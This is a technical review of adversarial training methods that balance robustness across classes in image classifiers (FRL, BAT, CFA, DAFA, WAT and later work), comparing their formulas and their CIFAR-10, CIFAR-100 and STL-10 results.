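The disagreement most likely comes from the training loss. The sweep in *CFA* uses standard adversarial training, the same loss with which Lee and colleagues found that larger margins for hard classes did harm. The two papers are therefore consistent for that loss. Harm from larger margins doesn't prove that smaller ones would help, but it makes CFA's direction more plausible.

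Under TRADES, the results are harder to reconcile. Lee and colleagues applied CFA to TRADES in its original training setup and tested its parts on CIFAR-10. In these runs, CFA changed both the margin and the value of $\beta$ for each class:

| Training method | Average natural accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.1% | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| TRADES with CFA's margins and $\beta$ values | 81.7% | 49.8% | 22.6% |
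| TRADES with weight averaging | 84.0% | 50.6% | 22.2% |
| TRADES with weight averaging and CFA's margins and $\beta$ values | 81.7% | 51.0% | 23.2% |

CFA's settings added 2.2 points to worst-class robust accuracy without weight averaging and 1.0 point with it. The 2.2-point gain is almost the same as DAFA's, which came with margins in the opposite direction, and is only slightly larger than the variation between models, which was 1.7 points for each method. When CFA also used its own form of weight averaging, which accounts for class differences, worst-class robust accuracy reached 27.6%. Most of CFA's benefit in these tests therefore came from its weight averaging, and the effect of its margins can't be separated from that of its $\beta$ values in this experiment.

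Wei and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ for the worst class lowers average natural accuracy without making that class more robust. Lee and colleagues cite this finding and report similar results, so they use the same $\beta$ for every class. CFA's gain under TRADES may come from its $\beta$ values, while its margins contribute nothing or even do slight harm.

The effect of a larger margin may also depend on when in training it is applied. *CFA* argues that FRL succeeds because larger margins for hard classes help late in training. According to Zhi and colleagues, FRL fine-tunes a model that is already robust, whereas CFA trains from scratch. A plausible reason for the late benefit is that stronger perturbations reduce robust overfitting by making it harder for the model to memorise its training images. A larger margin could then preserve robustness at the end of training even if it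 would have slowed learning at the start.

An experiment with DAFA partly tests this idea. DAFA normally introduces its class differences at epoch 70 of 110. When Lee and colleagues introduced them at epoch 10 instead, worst-class robust accuracy was 29.6%, compared with 30.5% at the usual start. This difference is within the variation between models, so starting early did little harm. But these runs changed the loss weights as well as the margins, so a benefit from the weights could have hidden some early harm from the margins.

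A direct test of whether hard classes should have larger or smaller margins would multiply their margins by, for example, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and adjust the margins of neighbouring classes to keep the average at 8/255. Every run would need the same $\beta$, loss weights and form of weight averaging. The test would also need several random seeds, and results for each class at both the best and the last checkpoint. Running it with both TRADES and standard adversarial training would show whether the answer depends on the loss. Until developers have such results for their own data, it is reasonable to start with equal margins and change the loss weights first.

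## Methods for setting class margins, and how they compare

Four published methods perturb some classes more strongly than others during training. FRL and DAFA give hard classes larger margins than similar, easier classes, while BAT and CFA in effect give hard classes smaller margins. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, DAFA had the highest worst-class robust accuracy, about nine points above ordinary TRADES. A method that changes only the loss weights was within two points of DAFA.

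| Method | What it measures | When | Perturbations for hard classes | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | Each class's natural and boundary error | Repeatedly, while fine-tuning a robust model | Larger | Loss weights |
| BAT | Whether the attack has fooled the model yet | At every attack step | Smaller | Adds a penalty on confident predictions |
| CFA | Each class's robust accuracy | Repeatedly, after a warm-up | Smaller | $\beta$ for each class, weight averaging |
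| DAFA | How strongly the model confuses each pair of classes | Once, after 70 of 110 epochs | Larger | Loss weights |

### FRL

Xu and colleagues designed fair robust learning (FRL) to fine-tune a model that is already robust. The developer chooses a tolerance for natural error, $\tau_1$, and one for boundary error, $\tau_2$. Xu and colleagues used tolerances of 5 or 7 percentage points in their experiments. The goal of training is to keep every class's errors from exceeding the average by more than these tolerances.

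The program holds back 300 training images per class for validation. In each round, it measures the errors of each class $i$ on these images and updates two multipliers at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\phi^i_{nat} \leftarrow \phi^i_{nat} + \alpha\big(\mathcal{R}_{nat}(f, i) - \mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) - \tau_1\big)$$

$$\phi^i_{bdy} \leftarrow \phi^i_{bdy} + \alpha\big(\mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f, i) - \mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f) - \tau_2\big)$$

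It then trains the model with a loss like that of TRADES. A larger $\phi^i_{nat}$ gives the class more weight in the cross-entropy term, and a larger $\phi^i_{bdy}$ gives it more weight in the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues call this version "reweight". In the "remargin" version, the program changes the class margin instead of the weight on the penalty:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\big(\alpha\,(\mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f, i) - \tau_2)\big)$$

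No margin may exceed 16/255. A third version changes both the weights and the margins.

The printed formula for the margins doesn't subtract the average boundary error, although the formula for the weights does. Suppose the boundary errors stay at the values in the earlier CIFAR-10 table, 53.9% for deer and 28.2% for cars, for 40 updates with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau_2 = 5\%$. With the printed formula, the margin for cars grows from 8 to 12.7 levels and the margin for deer reaches the cap of 16. With the average subtracted, the margin for deer would rise to only 9.7 levels and the margin for cars would fall to 5.8. Anyone who reimplements FRL should check which version the program uses, because the printed one raises the margin for nearly every class.

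Xu and colleagues added the margin rule because putting a larger weight on the boundary error did not work well enough. When they raised this weight for the deer class alone, up to 4.5 times that of the other classes, the boundary error for deer fell but the natural error for deer rose. When they instead raised the margin for deer, up to 2.5 times the original, the boundary error fell and the natural error did not rise.

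They tested all three versions on CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack at 8/255 and tolerances of 5 points:

| Training method | Average natural | Worst-class natural | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, margins | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
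| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Class weights improved the worst class's natural accuracy the most, and combining them with class margins improved its robust accuracy the most. Changing the margins also raised average robust accuracy by 4.5 points over standard adversarial training, which suggests that the average margin grew. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on stronger attacks overall rather than from giving classes different margins.

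On SVHN, the combination improved every measure compared with standard adversarial training. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 26.3% to 36.0%, average robust accuracy from 53.6% to 56.1%, and average natural accuracy from 90.6% to 92.3%.

### BAT

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the class differences to two imbalances in the attack. Some classes take fewer steps to attack than others, and the model misclassifies attacked images into some classes much more often than others. Balance adversarial training (BAT) addresses each imbalance with a separate part of the loss.

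BAT attacks each image as TRADES does but stops as soon as the model misclassifies it. The program keeps two images from this attack, the last one that the model classified correctly, $x_c$, and the first one that it got wrong, $x_a$. Both are close to the decision boundary. The loss is

$$L_{CE}(x_c, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x_a)\big) + \alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(u \,\Vert\, p(x_c)) + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\Vert\, p(x_a))\big]$$

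where $u$ gives every class the same probability. The terms in square brackets discourage the model from favouring any particular class near the boundary.

In BAT, the differences between classes arise image by image, as in friendly adversarial training, rather than from a margin set for each class. Cat images are usually easy to attack, so their perturbations are short, while many car images are perturbed by the full budget.

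BAT's measured robust accuracy is much lower under adaptive auto attack than under 20-step PGD. Using PGD, Sun and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 55.5% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 29.7%, compared with 52.6% and 26.2% for TRADES at $\beta = 6$. Lee and colleagues trained BAT with its original code, tested it with adaptive auto attack, and measured only 45.9% and 17.8%. A failed reproduction is unlikely to explain the gap, because the natural accuracies in the two papers nearly match, at 87.1% and 87.2% on average and 74.1% and 74.0% for the worst class.

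The attack is the more likely explanation. TRADES also scored lower in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but only by 3 points of average robust accuracy, compared with nearly 10 for BAT. The terms with $u$ push the wrong classes towards similar probabilities, and PGD on the cross-entropy is weak when those probabilities are similar. BAT therefore probably makes a model look more robust than it is, as GAIRAT does, though its high natural accuracy seems to be real.

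### CFA

*CFA* sets the margin from the model's current robust accuracy on each class, $a_y$:

$$\epsilon_y = (\lambda_1 + a_y)\,\epsilon$$

In the code that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) released for *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* (CFA), the example command sets the constant $\lambda_1$ to 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy then has a margin of 6.4/255, and one with 70% has a margin of 9.6/255. When CFA runs with TRADES, a rule of the same form sets $\beta$ for each class, so hard classes also have a weaker robustness penalty.

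Under CFA's formula, the average margin rises with the model's average robust accuracy instead of staying at 8/255. Early in training, when that accuracy might be 20%, the average margin is only 5.6/255. Some of CFA's effect could therefore come from increasing the average margin during training.

The third part of CFA is selective weight averaging, which leaves a checkpoint out of the average if its robust accuracy on the worst class of a validation set is below a threshold. The example command sets this threshold to 20%.

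Most of CFA's gain comes from this selective averaging, which raised worst-class robust accuracy from 22.6% with no averaging to 27.6%. It also lowered average natural accuracy by 1.9 points compared with ordinary averaging. Lee and colleagues did not test selective averaging with equal margins, so it's unclear whether CFA's margins contribute anything.

Selective averaging helped DAFA much less than it helped CFA. In the same training setup, DAFA's worst-class robust accuracy was 29.7% without averaging, 30.0% with ordinary averaging and 30.5% with selective averaging. This is probably because few of DAFA's later checkpoints fall below the 20% threshold, so selective averaging excludes few of them. CFA's worst-class accuracy is much closer to 20%, so the threshold can exclude many poor checkpoints.

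### DAFA

DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) measures which classes the model confuses. It first runs ordinary TRADES for 70 epochs and records the model's probabilities on the attacked training images. For each true class $i$, it then averages the probability the model gives to each class $j$ and calls this average $p_i(j)$. A high $p_i(i)$ means class $i$ is easy, and a high $p_i(j)$ for a different class $j$ means the model often confuses class $i$ with class $j$.

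The program then computes one multiplier for each class (Equation 8 in the paper):

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} \Big( \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) < p_j(j)]\; p_i(j)\, p_j(j) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) > p_j(j)]\; p_j(i)\, p_i(i) \Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the scale of the changes. For each pair of classes, the method moves some of the easier class's multiplier to the harder class. It moves more when the model often mistakes the harder class for the easier one, and when the easier class is very easy. These transfers don't change the total, so the average multiplier stays at 1.

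Suppose that a model with three classes has these average probabilities:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ship | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Cats are the hardest class and ships the easiest. With $\lambda = 1$, there are three transfers:

- Dogs give cats 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Ships give cats 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Ships give dogs 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

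The multipliers and margins are then:

| Class | Calculation | Multiplier | Class margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 + 0.24 + 0.09 | 1.33 | 10.6/255 |
| Dog | 1 − 0.24 + 0.09 | 0.85 | 6.8/255 |
| Ship | 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 | 0.82 | 6.6/255 |

DAFA transfers much more margin to cats from dogs than from ships, as intended, but ships end up with the smallest margin because they lose some to both of the other classes and gain none. An easy class that several hard classes occasionally resemble can therefore lose as much margin as a hard class's neighbours do.

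For the remaining 40 epochs, the multiplier scales the class's loss weight and margin but not $\beta$, so the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$W_y\, L_{CE}(x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le W_y \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

DAFA adds almost no computation because it computes the multipliers only once, from probabilities that training has already produced. Unlike FRL and CFA, it also needs no validation set.

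A multiplier can become negative when there are many classes, because an easy class's multiplier may be reduced to raise those of many others. Lee and colleagues prevent this by setting a positive minimum. A developer with 100 classes should check the multipliers before continuing training, especially with a larger $\lambda$.

### How strongly to apply DAFA

Lee and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. A value of zero is ordinary TRADES.

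| $\lambda$ | Average natural | Worst-class natural | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% | 64.5% | 48.4% | 32.0% |
| 2.0 | 79.8% | 62.2% | 47.4% | 29.3% |

Worst-class robust accuracy peaks at $\lambda = 1.5$, but worst-class natural accuracy peaks at $\lambda = 0.5$ and at 1.5 is below the TRADES baseline. The most likely reason is that the classes whose multipliers shrink become the new worst classes. In the three-class example, the dogs' margin would fall to 6.2 levels and their loss weight to 0.78 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

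The main results use $\lambda = 1$ for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for CIFAR-100 and STL-10. On CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 1.5 gains 1.5 points, only slightly more than the variation between models, and lowers average natural accuracy by 0.8 points and worst-class natural accuracy by 3.4. A value of 1 is a sensible default, and 0.5 is a good choice when natural accuracy matters more.

DAFA also changes the advice about $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 had no measurable effect on the worst class with ordinary TRADES, but with DAFA it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 27.4% to 30.5% and lowered average natural accuracy by 3.0 points. Raising $\beta$ to 9 gave no further gain.

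The exact measure of similarity seems to matter little. Worst-class robust accuracy was 29.6% when Lee and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the similarity between the classes' average features, and 30.2% when they used how often the model mistakes the easier class for the harder one. Adding DAFA to adversarial weight perturbation raised worst-class robust accuracy from 20.7% to 28.3%.

### WAT: equal margins and unequal weights

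Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, leave every margin at 8/255 and change only the loss weights. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) uses the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for dividing weight among several options according to their past results. After each epoch, the program computes the TRADES loss for each class on validation images. The weight of class $k$ in epoch $t$ is

$$w^t_k = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{i<t} L^{val}_k(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\eta \sum_{i<t} L^{val}_j(f^i)\big)}$$

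where $f^i$ is the model after epoch $i$. The average loss over all classes counts as one more option, so the model keeps some incentive to do well overall.

The weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so a persistent difference in loss between classes has a growing effect. If the loss on cats exceeds the loss on ships by 1 in every epoch and $\eta$ is 0.1, cats have 2.7 times the weight of ships after 10 epochs and 20 times after 30. In practice, the larger weight should reduce the loss on cats and slow the growth of this ratio.

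Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst-class loss, but it is weaker than it first appears. It concerns

$$\max_k \min_t L^{val}_k(f^t)$$

so each class may achieve its lowest loss at a different checkpoint. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that any single checkpoint does well on every class. It also includes a term of $\log(K+1)/(T\eta)$, which is 0.24 for 10 classes, 100 epochs and $\eta = 0.1$, on a loss that the theorem scales to lie between 0 and 1.

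The experiments are more convincing. Li and Liu tested two networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The table gives average and worst-class robust accuracy. Cost-sensitive learning is an earlier method by Benz and colleagues that weights each class according to its robust accuracy.

| Training method | ResNet-18: average | ResNet-18: worst class | WRN-34-10: average | WRN-34-10: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
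| TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% | 51.2% | 20.9% |
| FRL, weights | 46.1% | 25.4% | 48.4% | 27.1% |
| FRL, weights and margins | 45.9% | 26.1% | 49.0% | 28.6% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 40.3% | 29.2% | 43.1% | 29.4% |
| WAT | 46.0% | 30.1% | 49.1% | 30.7% |

WAT had about the same average robust accuracy as FRL and higher worst-class robust accuracy, without giving classes different margins. Adding margins to FRL's weights raised its worst-class robust accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. In the original FRL experiments, adding margins raised it by 3.8 points under PGD, so the benefit of FRL's margins appears smaller under a stronger attack.

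Like $\lambda$ in DAFA, the rate $\eta$ controls the trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 22.6% to 30.1% and lowered the average from 47.7% to 46.0%. At 0.5, the worst class gained one more point and the average lost another two.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues compared all five methods with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using adaptive auto attack with the same test budget for every class:

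| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA does best on the worst class, and CFA does best on average. Lee and colleagues, who developed DAFA, ran the whole comparison, so it isn't independent. But they used each method's original code and its recommended settings for CIFAR-10, and they reported FRL's best result for the worst class, which favours FRL. Their figures agree fairly well with those of Li and Liu, who found 26.1% for FRL and 30.1% for WAT.

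In their original settings, CFA and BAT train for 200 epochs, FRL fine-tunes an existing model, and only CFA uses weight averaging. Because of these differences, Lee and colleagues also ran DAFA in each method's training setup. DAFA's worst-class robust accuracy was higher than the original method's each time, at 29.1% in FRL's setup, 29.6% in BAT's and 29.7% in CFA's. This is good evidence that DAFA's lead doesn't come from its training schedule.

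However, CFA's higher average in the table comes mainly from weight averaging. With ordinary weight averaging in CFA's setup, TRADES had an average robust accuracy of 50.6% and a worst-class accuracy of 22.2%, while DAFA had 50.6% and 30.0%. This is the most attractive result in the comparison because the worst class gained almost eight points with no change in the average.

DAFA's lead over WAT in worst-class accuracy is less certain. The gap is 2.0 points, but results varied by about 1.0 point between DAFA models and 1.3 points between WAT models. The WAT paper also reports a figure within half a point of DAFA's, although under a different attack. DAFA has a clearer advantage in average robust accuracy, which is 2.8 points higher.

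### CIFAR-100 and STL-10

The results on the other two datasets are weaker. The table gives average and worst-class robust accuracy from the same comparison:

| Method | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: worst class | STL-10: average | STL-10: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 25.6% | 1.3% | 31.4% | 7.7% |
| FRL | 24.9% | 1.8% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| CFA | 23.5% | 1.7% | 31.9% | 7.7% |
| BAT | 23.4% | 0.2% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
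| WAT | 22.7% | 1.9% | 27.0% | 6.7% |
| DAFA | 25.1% | 2.3% | 30.0% | 10.7% |

On CIFAR-100, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, which amounts to one more correct image out of the 100 test images in a class. No method in the table made the worst class usefully robust, and the differences between the methods are too small to rank them.

STL-10 has 800 test images per class, so DAFA's gain of three points is about 24 images. The other methods gained almost nothing there or made the worst class less robust. WAT and FRL may have failed because they take validation images from a training set of only 500 images per class, while DAFA keeps all of its training images. FRL's usual 300 validation images per class would be more than half of that set.

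### The score rho

Li and Liu proposed a score that combines the changes in worst-class and average accuracy. If $A_{wc}$ and $A$ are the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and $A'_{wc}$ and $A'$ are the new method's, then

$$\rho = \frac{A'_{wc} - A_{wc}}{A_{wc}} - \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

The first part is the relative gain on the worst class and the second is the relative loss in average accuracy. Subtracting a loss is the same as adding the signed change, so the score can also be written as

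$$\rho = \frac{A'_{wc} - A_{wc}}{A_{wc}} + \frac{A' - A}{A}$$

Lee and colleagues print the second version of the formula with a minus sign between the terms, which would raise a method's score when its average accuracy fell. The scores in their tables fit the correct formula, which adds the terms. For DAFA on CIFAR-10, the relative change is +0.433 for the worst class and −0.015 for the average. These add up to the reported score of 0.42, while the printed formula would give 0.45. For FRL, the reported score is 0.11, while the printed formula would give 0.32. The scores of the other methods are 0.32 for CFA, 0.27 for WAT and −0.24 for BAT.

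Li and Liu introduced $\rho$ because the variance of accuracy across classes can be misleading. A method can reduce this variance by lowering accuracy on the classes where it was high. In their tests with the C&W attack, cost-sensitive learning had a tenth of the variance of TRADES but also the lowest average robust accuracy, at 41.6% compared with 50.4% for TRADES.

However, the score $\rho$ measures changes in worst-class and average accuracy relative to the baseline, so a very low baseline worst-class accuracy inflates it. One point of worst-class accuracy counts as much as 2.3 points of average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19 points on CIFAR-100. DAFA therefore has a $\rho$ of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, much higher than on CIFAR-10, for correctly classifying one more image. The two accuracies are more informative than $\rho$, and a paper that reports the score should always give them too.

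### Which classes pay for the gain

The averages show roughly how much the other classes lose. If average robust accuracy over ten classes falls by one point, the ten accuracies fall by ten points in total. If the worst class gained five points, the other nine must have lost 15 between them.

The table applies this calculation to the results of Lee and colleagues, comparing each method with TRADES in that method's own training setup. The baselines for CFA and for the last row use ordinary weight averaging. If a different class becomes the worst, the real loss for the other nine is larger than the calculated loss.

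| Method | Gain in worst-class robust accuracy | Average robust loss in the other nine classes | Change in average natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 5.3 points | 5.2 points | +1.1 points |
| WAT | 7.0 points | 3.6 points | −1.3 points |
| CFA | 5.5 points | 0.4 points | −4.2 points |
| DAFA | 9.2 points | 1.9 points | −0.4 points |
| DAFA with weight averaging | 7.8 points | 0.9 points | −0.8 points |

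FRL reduces the other classes' accuracy under attack the most. It restrains classes according to how easy they are, so much of the loss falls on cars, ships and trucks. Sun and colleagues likewise criticize FRL for narrowing the gap partly by making the better classes worse.

CFA reduces the other classes' robustness very little. Its main drawback is that average natural accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked images, is more than four points lower. BAT, by contrast, raised average natural accuracy by 3.7 points over TRADES in its own experimental setup, but its average and worst-class robust accuracy both fell.

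DAFA gives up more robustness on the animals that resemble the hard class, such as dogs when the hard class is cats. Lee and colleagues report that it restrains the animal classes more than FRL does and the vehicles less. An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this choice. They removed cars, frogs, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 and repeated standard adversarial training. The worst class's robust error fell only from 81.2% to 80.5%. Making the model less robust on these easy classes is therefore unlikely to help the hardest class much more than removing them did.

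Shifting the accuracy loss to similar classes isn't always acceptable. In a system that reads road signs, the sign most similar to a vulnerable one may matter just as much. Neither the worst-class accuracy nor $\rho$ shows which classes lose accuracy, so a developer should look at the change in every class's accuracy and decide which losses the application can tolerate.

### Newer methods with equal margins

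Most newer methods change the loss weights or the labels and leave the margins alone. Several treat the mix of classes as another thing that an adversary can choose. The model then has to do well on the worst mix, within some limit on how far the mix can move from equal shares. In a common form of this idea, which statisticians call distributionally robust optimisation, the weights solve

$$\max_w \; \sum_k w_k L_k - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(w \,\Vert\, u)$$

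where $L_k$ is the loss on class $k$, $u$ is the equal mix and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights stay near it. The solution is $w_k \propto \exp(L_k/\gamma)$. With losses of 2.0 for cats, 1.5 for dogs and 0.5 for ships and $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

This resembles the rule in WAT, but the weights depend only on the current losses, so they can fall again as soon as a class improves. WAT takes longer to adjust because it adds up the losses from every past epoch.

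*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) applies this approach in a method called FAAL. It compares FAAL with standard adversarial training, TRADES, CFA and WAT under AutoAttack, using PreActResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The paper reports that FAAL had the best worst-class accuracy, both natural and robust, and lost less average robustness than the other methods. The same difficulty as before appears on CIFAR-100, where CFA's worst-class robust accuracy was 2%, or two of the class's 100 test images.

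Zhi and colleagues object that most earlier methods choose class weights by rules of thumb and explore only a few of the possible combinations. Their method, class optimal distribution adversarial training, optimises the weights and the model's parameters together and has theoretical guarantees. A guarantee about the weights still depends on measuring each class's worst-case loss correctly, and PGD can only approximate that loss.

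Anti-bias soft label distillation changes the training labels instead. A robust teacher model supplies a probability for each class, and a student model learns to match them. The method divides the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature, which is lower for hard classes, to make their labels sharper, and higher for easy ones, to make theirs smoother. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 smooths them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A sharper label pushes the student harder towards the true class, which partly has the effect of a larger loss weight.

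*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), which proposes this method, also describes three other approaches that don't set class margins. Fair-ARD trains a student model to learn from a robust teacher, giving more weight to more vulnerable classes. Fairly adversarial training, by Ma and colleagues, penalizes the variance of the classes' errors under attack. Wu and colleagues discourage overconfident predictions. This approach may call for the same caution about weak attacks as BAT.

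*GF-Score* (2026) lists further training methods by Amerehi and Healy (2025), Mou and colleagues (2025), and Zhu and colleagues (2026). It also introduces a way to measure class differences in a finished model without retraining or attacking it. A developer evaluating someone else's model could use this to find the classes that most need a full attack. The newer training methods would be easier to compare if every paper included DAFA with ordinary weight averaging as a baseline.
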